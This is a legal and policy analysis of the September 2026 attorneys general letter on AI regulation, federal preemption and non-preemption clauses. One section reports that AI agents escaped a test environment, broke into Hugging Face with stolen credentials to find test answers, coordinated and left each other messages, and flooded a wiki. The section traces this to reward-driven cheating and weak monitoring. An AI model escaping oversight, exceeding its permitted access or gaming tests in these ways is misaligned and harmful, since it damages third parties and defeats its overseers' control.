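# The September 2026 attorneys general letter on AI and state law, compared with earlier coalition letters

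## What is federal preemption, and what part do state attorneys general play in it?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law in the United States. When Congress legislates on a subject within its power, a state rule that interferes with the federal law loses its force, and state judges must apply the federal law. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have written to Washington to oppose these efforts. In a letter dated 23 September 2026, 26 attorneys general went further by asking Congress to regulate the AI industry and preserve the states' ability to oversee it, as the Illinois Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*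 (2026).

### Express, field and conflict preemption

The power to preempt comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, federal laws, and treaties supreme. These bind state judges even when a state's own constitution conflicts with them, according to the GPO's *Article VI—Supreme Law* (2022), part of the official annotated Constitution. The National Constitution Center notes that Congress has at least some authority to put whole topics off limits to state law.

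In a primer for Congress, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, sort the Supreme Court's cases by how Congress shows its intent:

- Express preemption: a federal statute or regulation displaces state law in so many words. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", so states could not enforce their own guidelines on fare advertising.
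- Field preemption: federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room. Arizona could not make it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying alien registration papers, even though the state was only backing up the federal rule.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. If federal law forbade selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade selling them with less than 8%, the state law would fall.

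How much state law an express preemption clause displaces depends almost entirely on its wording. The phrase "related to" is very broad, while "covering", the word in the Federal Railroad Safety Act, is narrower. In a case about a collision at a level crossing, the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits displaced the state-law claim about the train's speed, but it allowed the claim about inadequate warning devices because the federal rules did not substantially take in that subject. A clause barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones displaces them even if a company could comply with both. Even when a clause is narrow, courts can still find implied preemption (field or conflict) outside its terms. Congress can also add a non-preemption clause stating that the statute does not displace state law.

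In doubtful cases, courts are supposed to presume that federal law does not preempt state law. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) says courts begin with this presumption, which slightly overstates how consistently they apply it. Adkins and colleagues list a run of cases in which the Supreme Court found preemption without mentioning the presumption, and in 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply where a statute has an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since stopped applying it to such statutes, while one still applies it in areas that states have historically regulated. A federal AI law meant to displace state law would very likely have an express clause, so the states can't count on the presumption to protect them if that clause is broadly worded.

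### Who displaces state law: Congress, an agency or the president

Federal agencies, as well as Congress, can displace state law. When an agency's rule or ruling does so, it is called agency preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), for example, a Department of Transportation standard let carmakers choose among passive restraints, and the Supreme Court held that the standard blocked state-law claims that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed.

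Some lawyers think agencies should have no power to preempt state law. In a 2015 article, David Rubenstein argues that administrative actions are not among the "Laws" that the Supremacy Clause makes supreme. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have also doubted that an agency's mere policy can preempt state law. *Geier* concerned a formal regulation, though, and the more practical question in most disputes is whether Congress gave the agency authority over the subject at all. That question is central to the states' quarrel with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

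A president acting alone is in an even weaker position, because the clause does not list executive orders. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order calling for a national AI standard in place of "50 discordant State ones". A critic quoted by S&P Global (2025) objected that a president cannot overrule state laws "by decree". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC says federal agencies cannot do so either.

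The order instead gave federal agencies until 11 March 2026 to take various steps towards preemption. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Justice Department met the deadline. On 9 January the department set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state AI laws that, in its view, unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. Under this approach, a state law stays in force until a judge agrees with the department.

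### Moratorium or federal standard, floor or ceiling

Preemption proposals also differ in what, if anything, would replace state law. People often think of preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards, which is how the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it. A moratorium bans states from enacting or enforcing AI laws for a set period, with or without federal rules.

The moratorium that Zweifel-Keegan described in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws for ten years without creating federal AI rules for companies to follow in the meantime. One exception, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, would have let states enforce laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy.

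The Senate then proposed a "temporary pause" that made a state's access to a pool of federal infrastructure money depend on compliance, as IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers* explained. This was pressure more than preemption in the strict sense, since a state willing to forgo the money could keep its laws. The draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 combined a federal framework with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

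Congress may regulate private parties but may not issue orders to states, so the Supreme Court requires a preemption clause to give rights to private actors or restrict them. The airline statute passes that test, although its wording seems to address the states, because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of state control over fares and routes. That statute mostly removed regulation, so the lack of new federal rules probably would not by itself make a moratorium on state AI laws unconstitutional, as long as courts could read it as giving AI companies a similar right.

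A federal rule can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. A state could require reports within three days if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

A rule's text doesn't always show whether it is only a floor or also a ceiling. In *Geier*, the Court treated the restraint standard as both because giving carmakers a choice was an important federal goal. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), another safety standard also let carmakers choose, this time between two seatbelt types, but the Court let a state-law claim proceed because that choice was not a significant objective. Carmakers and injured passengers needed years of litigation to find out which kind of rule they had. If Congress wants a federal AI law to be only a floor, it would do well to say so in the statute.

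### What a state attorney general does

All 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories have an attorney general, 56 in all. NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* lists typical duties such as advising state agencies, representing the state in court, bringing civil suits on its behalf and proposing legislation. Attorneys general also enforce some federal statutes, such as environmental laws, so giving them a role in enforcing a federal AI law would have precedent.

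Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to NAAG. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses by secret ballot in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Most attorneys general therefore have their own mandate from voters and can take a position on AI that their governor, or their party in Washington, does not share.

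Preemption threatens the power of state attorneys general because they can no longer enforce a state law once federal law displaces it. They defend state laws in court when companies or the federal government argue that federal law overrides them. NAAG's list of Supreme Court cases involving attorneys general includes a challenge to Virginia's ban on uranium mining under the federal Atomic Energy Act, which the ban survived in 2019. Attorneys general also lobby Congress not to write preemption clauses.

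Federal preemption could take away powers that state attorneys general already use against AI companies. Their most flexible tool is the state statute against unfair and deceptive acts and practices, a general consumer-protection law that applies to chatbots much as it applies to used-car dealers. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised that state regulators need not wait for AI-specific legislation. For example, on 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, named them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or themselves. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for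 children and will keep improving them.

The complaints apply old legal theories to new products. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, considers Arizona's complaint the best guide to these theories. Arizona alleges deception through false statements about safety, human oversight and suitability for teenagers, and through hiding design features that foster dependence. It also alleges unfairness in releasing an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and in offering unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Arkansas adds common-law claims such as negligence and defective design, and Montana also relies on its privacy statute.

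No court has ruled on these allegations. The remedies sought are civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specified safeguards. The states are also working together on individual companies. On the day of the OpenAI suits, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, seeking protection for users' private conversations in any sale, as the Illinois Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

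Whether federal preemption of "AI laws" would reach a general consumer-protection statute depends on the drafting. The R Street Institute called this a key question about the 2025 moratorium and thought courts might confine ambiguous wording to laws aimed directly at AI. Older case law offers some support for that reading. In 2015 the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, despite heavy federal regulation of the industry, because the antitrust law applied to all businesses and not just gas companies. A clause containing the words "related to" could still cover more laws.

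### What a coalition letter can do

A coalition letter, signed by the attorneys general of several jurisdictions, has no legal force, so it can't stop a bill, bind an agency or decide a case. It puts the position of elected law-enforcement officials on the record and shows legislators how many of them share it and which parties they belong to.

Attorneys general usually send joint letters through NAAG, whose members are the 56 attorneys general and their staff. It is nonpartisan, is not a federal agency and does not file lawsuits. Its rules make it hard to get a letter issued in its name. Under the May 2026 rules (NAAG, 2026), at least two Democratic and two Republican attorneys general must sponsor a letter, and their colleagues get at least ten business days to sign. Once the draft is circulating, any change, even to its grammar, voids every signature. The letter goes out on NAAG letterhead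 if at least 36 attorneys general sign; otherwise, NAAG returns it to the sponsors, who send it themselves.

The November 2025 AI letter had 36 signatories, exactly the number required to use the letterhead. The September 2026 letter had only 26, though they still came from both parties.

However, a missing signature is poor evidence that an attorney general wants to leave AI alone. Arkansas, Iowa, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia did not sign the November letter, according to the list in Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, but all five sued OpenAI within a year.

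The letters were probably one pressure among several, and it is hard to know whether they changed any votes. The Senate struck the ten-year moratorium on 1 July 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), within weeks of NAAG's May letter. The vote was 99 to 1, according to CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive*. A second attempt failed in December, soon after the November letter. Cohen Seglias, a law firm, credits the attorneys general with pushing back successfully. The timing is consistent with that, but Florida's Republican governor also rejected the ban, and the National Conference of State Legislatures opposed any federal override.

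### Federal attempts to limit state AI laws, May 2025 to December 2026

The list gives each federal attempt or its outcome, with the coalition letter that answered it where there was one.

- May 2025: The House Energy and Commerce Committee publishes a ten-year moratorium for the budget bill. NAAG answers with its letter of May 2025.
- June 2025: The Senate version turns the ban into a "temporary pause" tied to federal funding.
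- 1 July 2025: The Senate strikes the moratorium from the bill.
- 17 November 2025: News breaks that House Republican leaders may put preemption in the annual defence bill, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. NAAG answers with its letter of 25 November.
- December 2025: The defence bill goes forward without the ban.
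- December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order on a national AI framework.
- December 2025 to January 2026: With preemption of state AI laws under discussion at the FCC, groups of states file reply comments against it on 17 December and 15 January.
- 9 January 2026: The Justice Department creates its AI Litigation Task Force.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their draft with three-year preemption, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the same day.
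- 23 September 2026: The 26 attorneys general write to Congress, citing recent incidents with AI agents and not any one preemption bill.
- December 2026: After the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard.

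## What did the 26 attorneys general ask Congress to do in September 2026?

According to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026), New York Attorney General Letitia James led the 26 attorneys general who sent the letter of 23 September 2026. They addressed it to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, and to the Democratic minority leaders, Hakeem Jeffries in the House and Chuck Schumer in the Senate. Johnson and Thune largely decide which bills come to a vote, so the attorneys general were bypassing the committees that draft AI legislation.

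Several of the signatories' offices announced the letter the next day, 24 September. The 26 signatories represent 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. Eight of the states are in the West (Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada, Arizona, New Mexico, Colorado and Hawaii), five are in New England (Vermont, Maine, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut) and four are in the Midwest (Wisconsin, Minnesota, Michigan and Illinois). The other seven are New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina and Oklahoma. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) lists only 23 states because it leaves out New York, which led the effort.

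### The incidents behind the letter

The attorneys general base their case on recent incidents in which AI agents escaped companies' test environments. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own by running programs and using other software. Companies usually test agents' riskier abilities in a closed environment with little or no internet access.

The main incident involved Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown party. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safeguards deliberately lowered. The models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called it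 "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

The basic facts are not in dispute, but the attorneys general go further than OpenAI on some points, including whether the company was monitoring its agents. *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans* (The Alpena News, 2026) reprints a release in which the office of Michigan's Dana Nessel alleges that OpenAI knew what the agents could do and "failed to monitor their activity or stop their exploits". In Connecticut Daily Intel's account of the letter, the attorneys general allege that OpenAI failed to monitor them *adequately*, which is easier to support.

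OpenAI's monitoring worked badly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 26 August 2026) says that one of the company's teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant the agents' activity was, and the company restarted its tests. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

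That timeline also fits a letter that 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, sent to Altman in early August, demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. They said that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own technology was responsible. Citing an interim report from Hugging Face, they counted more than 17,000 hostile actions by the agent. Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond is the only attorney general who signed both letters.

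Nessel's office says the agents' actions would have been criminal if a human had done them, while the Illinois Attorney General says they "would have likely" been criminal. The more cautious Illinois wording seems right, since hacking offences usually depend on intent and it is unclear whose intent would count when an agent acts without instructions.

The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of playing the incident down. They say the company first described a few agents going to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal, and that outside researchers then found a "swarm" of more than 1,200 agents that had been collaborating on more complex projects as early as May. OpenAI did use the phrase about extreme lengths in its July statement, but it also called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". By late August, it had acknowledged that the agents had been leaving messages for one another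 since May. The company seems at least as likely to have been slowly finding out what had happened as hiding it.

The accusation is more convincing in the case of DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site. Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the edits in late August. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reported that the agents' posts overwhelmed the site and that its moderator had trouble removing them.

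OpenAI acknowledged the event and called it a misalignment incident, meaning the agents had departed from their instructions or safety limits. However, the attorneys general say it did so only after the news reports, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks. A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI had acted in good faith and had left the wiki activity out of its report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated. This does not explain why OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki activity separately.

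The attorneys general add that Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese AI lab have since reported similar incidents. According to the Illinois Attorney General's release, agents from Anthropic and Meta entered the open web and "performed dangerous and unlawful actions". The release does not quote either company or describe what the agents did, so these cases are weaker evidence than the two involving OpenAI.

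None of this damaged a bank or a power grid, so the attorneys general are extrapolating when they warn that AI "could soon threaten" the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. OpenAI says the agents took limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect its own customers' data. But OpenAI extrapolates similarly, calling the incident a "warning shot" and predicting that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable abilities.

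### Why the attorneys general blame training and incentives

The attorneys general call the agents' behaviour a "direct result" of training. They blame reinforcement learning, a method in which a company rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalises it for failing. If the reward depends only on the result, the model can learn to cheat, and the attorneys general argue that this leads models to take reckless measures. They say the industry has known about the behaviour for years.

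OpenAI's own investigation partly supports them. It found that cheating grew more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The training then reinforced the cheating, which "may have contributed" to what happened later. But the company also found other causes. The agents almost never gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents also took on goals from other agents, and OpenAI had lowered the safeguards for the test. Training rewards therefore look like a major cause, but calling the incident their "direct result" is too simple.

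The claim that the industry has known for years also needs qualifying. The industry has long known that AI systems tend to cheat, but it had much less reason to expect agents to break into another company's systems, as they did in July. OpenAI itself points to an example from a decade ago, when an AI playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race, but that cheating stayed inside the game.

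The attorneys general accept that AI companies may be able to prevent such harms on their own, but write that "their incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed". OpenAI's decision in July to restart its tests before it understood the earlier warning signs is decent evidence for this. But OpenAI says that after the incident it locked away the model responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and accepted slower research in return for tighter controls. Those steps cost money, so a company's incentives don't all favour faster development, though OpenAI took them only after its agents had broken into another company.

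The attorneys general also quote employees of the AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that international coordination on AI development "will require government support". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that there was no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nessel's release also mentions that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation".

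These statements are useful evidence that federal rules are needed, because they come from people whose employers would have to obey them. Hubinger's figure, however, is a personal estimate that nobody can check. The statements also don't support the attorneys general's other aim, which is to keep state laws in force. "National" regulation could easily mean one federal rule in place of fifty state ones, so Congress could follow the industry's advice and still preempt every state AI law.

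The attorneys general write that they are already working to hold AI companies accountable under existing state laws, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters", as ABC News quotes them. They are conceding that the states need federal help, though they also want to keep their own powers. A state lawsuit usually comes after someone has been harmed, while federal testing might catch a dangerous model before it causes harm.

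### What the attorneys general asked for

The Illinois Attorney General's release lists five things that any federal scheme "must include". Connecticut Daily Intel reports another, on competition, which makes six:

- Federal oversight of safety testing and standards. Experts in AI model safety would lead it and would use consistent benchmarks. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had decided for itself how to run the test and which safeguards to switch off.
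- Incident response led by the government. It would work the same way for every company, and its findings would be public. OpenAI led the main investigation of the July incident itself, with help from outside advisers, although two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report.
- Safety leadership free of profit pressure. The release calls for "experienced leaders" who can make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". It does not make clear whether these people would work inside the companies or for the government.
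- International cooperation. Countries would work together to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence".
- Safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour. The likely reason is that rival companies agreeing to slow down can look a lot like a cartel.
- No preemption of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce the federal protections.

Most of the list consists of aims for Congress to turn into law. It does not name an agency to do the testing, specify how powerful a model must be before the rules apply, or set penalties. It also says little about training beyond a general call for safety and transparency "by design", even though the attorneys general blame training for the incidents. Government testing could catch a model that has learned to cheat, but the company would still be free to train the next one in the same way.

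The demand for public investigations follows most directly from the evidence. Both OpenAI incidents became public in stages, and outsiders found the wiki edits by searching the internet. If OpenAI had been required to report such incidents to a federal investigator, it could not have decided for itself whether to disclose the wiki edits.

### The wording on state laws and enforcement

According to the Illinois release, the attorneys general asked Congress for a "prohibition on preemption" of state laws and for state officials to have "full authority" to enforce the new federal rules. Congress could grant either request without the other. It could leave state laws in force and let only a federal agency enforce the new federal rules, or it could displace state laws and let attorneys general enforce the federal ones.

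The word "prohibition" suggests an explicit non-preemption clause, since a bill that didn't mention preemption would leave room for implied preemption. The release doesn't say whether the prohibition should also stop a federal agency from displacing state law through its own rules, which is surprising given the states' dispute with the FCC.

The two versions of the prohibition could protect different amounts of state law. The Illinois release refers to "state laws" in general, while the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) refers to "state AI regulation". Both versions would cover the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that the attorneys general cite. But the states that sued OpenAI in October relied largely on general consumer-protection statutes. A judge might not count those as AI regulation, so the Illinois wording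 is safer for the states.

The request on enforcement is also unclear in places. "Full authority" presumably means that a state could sue without a federal agency's permission, but it is unclear whether the state would have to notify the agency first, or stand aside if the agency had already brought its own case. The Illinois release also uses "state officials" where Minnesota's uses "state AGs", so the Illinois version could let other state regulators sue as well. However, these are press offices' summaries, so a one-word difference is weak evidence of what the letter meant.

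It is also unclear what the states would enforce. A state could sue a company that skipped a compulsory safety test or hid an incident, but it could do little to enforce international cooperation. The usefulness of the enforcement power therefore depends on how many firm duties Congress places on companies. Even full authority would give states very little if the federal law mostly set up an expert office and asked companies to cooperate with it.

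"Must include" makes both requests sound like conditions, but the Illinois release does not say that the signatories would prefer no federal law to one that preempts state laws. At least one of them has been open to preemption. *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, an earlier letter from Colorado's Attorney General, said preemption would be appropriate if the federal framework were robust and state attorneys general could enforce it. That position keeps state enforcement but gives up the protection of state laws. Weiser may have changed his mind since, or the joint letter may be firmer than his own view.

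### How the signatories presented the demand

Some signatories gave the states' role much more prominence than others. Keith Ellison of Minnesota put both halves of the demand in the subheading of his release. Oregon's Dan Rayfield wanted firm safety rules from Congress, but "without tying the hands of states" that want to act themselves, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*. Michigan's Nessel asked for federal oversight that would let states "retain the ability to protect their residents". Kwame Raoul of Illinois did not mention state authority in his own statement, although his office listed the demand at the end of its release.

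Others talked mainly about the danger. Washington's Nick Brown warned of "potentially existential risks" and said his state was working on stronger protections under its own laws but needed leadership from Congress. KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026), a report based on his office's release, does not mention preemption. James, who led the coalition, spoke of agents "breaking containment" and called for a regulatory framework. The week before, she had urged people in the AI industry to report unsafe conduct through her office's whistleblower portal, a way for a state to learn about such incidents without waiting for Congress.

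Connecticut Attorney General William Tong called President Trump "worse than useless". He said Connecticut was doing everything it could through its own laws and lawsuits, but needed "coherent, cohesive leadership from Washington". His criticism can't have made the letter more persuasive to Johnson and Thune, who lead the president's party in Congress.

The different emphases probably reflect different audiences. A voter who has just heard about runaway AI agents is unlikely to care much about a non-preemption clause, while a congressional aide drafting a bill will look for one immediately. Some press coverage also left out the demand that Congress not preempt state law. ABC News listed the calls for federal testing and international cooperation and mentioned a debate over the balance between federal and state power, but did not report that the attorneys general had taken a side.

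### The response from Washington and the industry

Neither the four congressional leaders nor the White House appears to have answered the letter publicly. When it came out, the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for federal AI regulation, according to Connecticut Daily Intel. Congress was more open to the idea. A week earlier, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were showing a broader willingness to regulate AI development, though it might not happen quickly. Because Congress was already under pressure, it will be hard to tell how much difference the attorneys general made.

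The AI companies do not seem to have replied either. Their leaders had already called for federal rules, so they had little reason to dispute most of the letter, and by staying quiet they avoided taking a position on state laws. OpenAI did reply to the Republican attorneys general in August, saying that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers under its board's safety committee and would publish its findings. It published them later that month, but it had first made that promise on 21 July, before Bird and her colleagues wrote.

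## How would a clause barring preemption work in a federal AI law?

Congress would write a non-preemption clause, also called a savings clause, to grant the "prohibition on preemption" that the attorneys general want. These clauses are usually a sentence or two near the end of a statute. Congress has written many of them, with widely varied wording, and Adkins and colleagues warn that there is little case law on them and that it depends on the exact wording. A clause stating only that the Act does not displace state law would protect the states less than it seems to.

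### Clauses that save stricter state laws

The simplest clause provides that "nothing in" the statute "may be construed to preempt or supersede" a particular kind of state law. Congress used this wording for programmes that promote beef, cut flowers and Hass avocados, where there was probably little to dispute. When Congress regulates companies, it often still preempts state laws that are "inconsistent" with the federal statute, and then has to define what counts as inconsistent.

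The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, whose privacy rules cover financial companies, limits preemption in two steps. First, according to the U.S. Code, those rules override a state law only if it is inconsistent with them, and then "only to the extent of the inconsistency". Second, a state law that gives people greater protection does not count as inconsistent. *Relationship of GLBA to State Privacy, Data Breach, and Insurance Laws* (Pepper, Ross and Diamond, 2023) describes how California has its own financial privacy statute alongside the federal one.

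However, a federal agency decides whether the state law is more protective. It can do so on its own initiative or when any interested party asks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had this job until 2010, when Congress gave it to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If Congress copied the clause into an AI law, a developer that disliked New York's rules could ask the agency to find that they weren't more protective. A sympathetic agency could then remove the state law's protection from preemption without a new vote in Congress, although the state could presumably challenge the finding in court.

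The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Bureau, has a similar clause for consumer finance. It also requires the Bureau to publish a proposal for a new consumer-protection regulation if a majority of states pass resolutions asking for one. The Bureau doesn't have to adopt the regulation, but it must explain why if it refuses. A similar provision could be useful in an AI law if the federal agency were slow to act.

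"Greater protection" is easy to judge when two laws differ only in a deadline, but much harder when one requires an annual audit by an outside firm and the other requires a federal safety test. A plain clause that saves all state AI laws, strict or lax, avoids that comparison and is closer to what the Illinois Attorney General says the coalition asked for. It would probably save city and county laws too. Adkins and colleagues cite two cases, on pesticides and tow trucks, in which the Supreme Court read a clause saving "State" authority to include local rules.

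### Displacing state law but letting states enforce the federal rule

Congress took a different approach to junk email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 displaces any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except for rules against falsity or deception. State laws that are not specific to email survive, including trespass, contract and tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), as do state laws on fraud and computer crime. In return, the Act lets state attorneys general sue spammers.

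An AI law on this model would displace most state rules written specifically for AI developers. The general consumer-protection statutes that eight states used against OpenAI in October 2026 would probably survive, because they apply to all kinds of businesses. The attorneys general would get the enforcement power they asked for but lose much of the state law they wanted to keep. Colorado's Weiser had been willing to accept roughly that bargain.

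The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) is less clear. Under the U.S. Code, states may not impose liability "inconsistent with the treatment" that the Act gives the same activities, which could be read as banning any additional state liability. In a case against Google, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Congress meant to displace only inconsistent state laws, according to the opinion on FindLaw. State-law claims that match the Act's own requirements can therefore go ahead. Congress could avoid years of argument over an AI law by listing the kinds of state law it wants to keep, as it did in CAN-SPAM.

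### Why courts can still find a conflict

A non-preemption clause does not necessarily stop a court from finding conflict preemption. Under the car-safety statute in *Geier*, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", but the Court still held that the claim against Honda was preempted.

Justice Breyer explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011) that the savings clause exempted injury suits from the statute's express preemption clause, but the ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law still applied. The Department of Transportation had sought a mix of airbags and other restraints. It feared a public backlash if it required airbags, worried that they could injure children, and hoped that variety would lead to cheaper and safer devices. A verdict that in effect required airbags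 would have defeated that plan.

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of the drug Phenergan, and a Vermont jury found that its maker, Wyeth, had not adequately warned of the danger. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, Stevens (2009) wrote for the majority. Vermont's highest court had called the FDA's rules "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Noonan (2009), and the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Lexplug's *Wyeth v. Levine* explains that Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law because an FDA regulation let it strengthen the warning on its own.

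The two cases are hard to reconcile completely. Justice Alito argued in dissent that *Wyeth* was incompatible with *Geier*, according to the Federalist Society. Breyer (2009), in *Wyeth v. Levine*, emphasised that the Court had not considered "a specific agency regulation bearing the force of law". This is probably the best way to distinguish the cases, since *Geier* involved a formal airbag regulation whose purpose the department had explained, while in *Wyeth* the FDA had approved one drug's label and left the company free to improve it.

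An AI law could produce either situation. Suppose a federal agency let developers choose among several safety-testing methods because it wanted to learn which worked best. A state law requiring one particular method would look much like the airbag suit, and a court might strike it down despite a savings clause. If the agency had instead set a minimum number of tests, a state that required more would have a much better case.

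The federal government's opinion can also affect the result. In both car cases, the Court gave weight to the government's view of whether the state-law claim obstructed the federal regulation. An administration hostile to state AI laws could therefore help a developer by telling the court that a state law was an obstacle to federal regulation. The states could respond by citing Justice Sotomayor's concurrence in *Williamson*, which repeated a warning from *Geier* that courts should not find preemption "too readily in the absence of clear evidence of a conflict".

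Congress could reduce the risk with careful drafting. The clause in *Geier* dealt only with the effect of obeying a federal standard. Congress could write that a stricter state law is not inconsistent with the federal one, as it did in Gramm-Leach-Bliley. It could also write that courts should find a conflict only when a company cannot obey both laws. Judges would then have far less room to strike down a state law for obstructing a broader federal purpose.

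### Would the clause bind federal agencies?

The states would also want the clause to stop federal agencies from preempting their laws. A clause that begins "nothing in this Act" should stop an agency from using that Act to preempt state laws, but it would do much less to stop an agency that relied on a different statute. The FCC, for example, would rely on its powers over communications, whatever their limits. To stop those agencies too, Congress would have to say that no federal agency may preempt state AI law under this Act or any other.

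Banking law offers a precedent for restraining an agency. The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, issued a regulation that hindered New York's efforts to enforce its fair-lending laws against them. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which NAAG lists among its notable preemption disputes, the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar states from enforcing such laws against national banks in court.

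Congress went further the next year with Dodd-Frank, which significantly restricted the Comptroller's power to preempt state laws, according to Wilmarth (2011). State consumer-protection laws aimed at banking are now preempted only if they prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's powers, the National Consumer Law Center (2022) explains, and courts review the agency's preemption regulations more closely. Dodd-Frank shows that Congress can limit an agency's power to preempt without abolishing it, though the attorneys general seem to want an outright ban.

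### Repeal and constitutional challenges

One Congress cannot bind the next, so a non-preemption clause lasts only until Congress changes it. Dodd-Frank reversed an earlier rule that let subsidiaries of national banks escape some state laws. A later Congress could instead limit state power, perhaps in a budget bill like the one that included the proposed moratorium in 2025. The clause would still help the states, because their opponents would have to win a vote to remove it.

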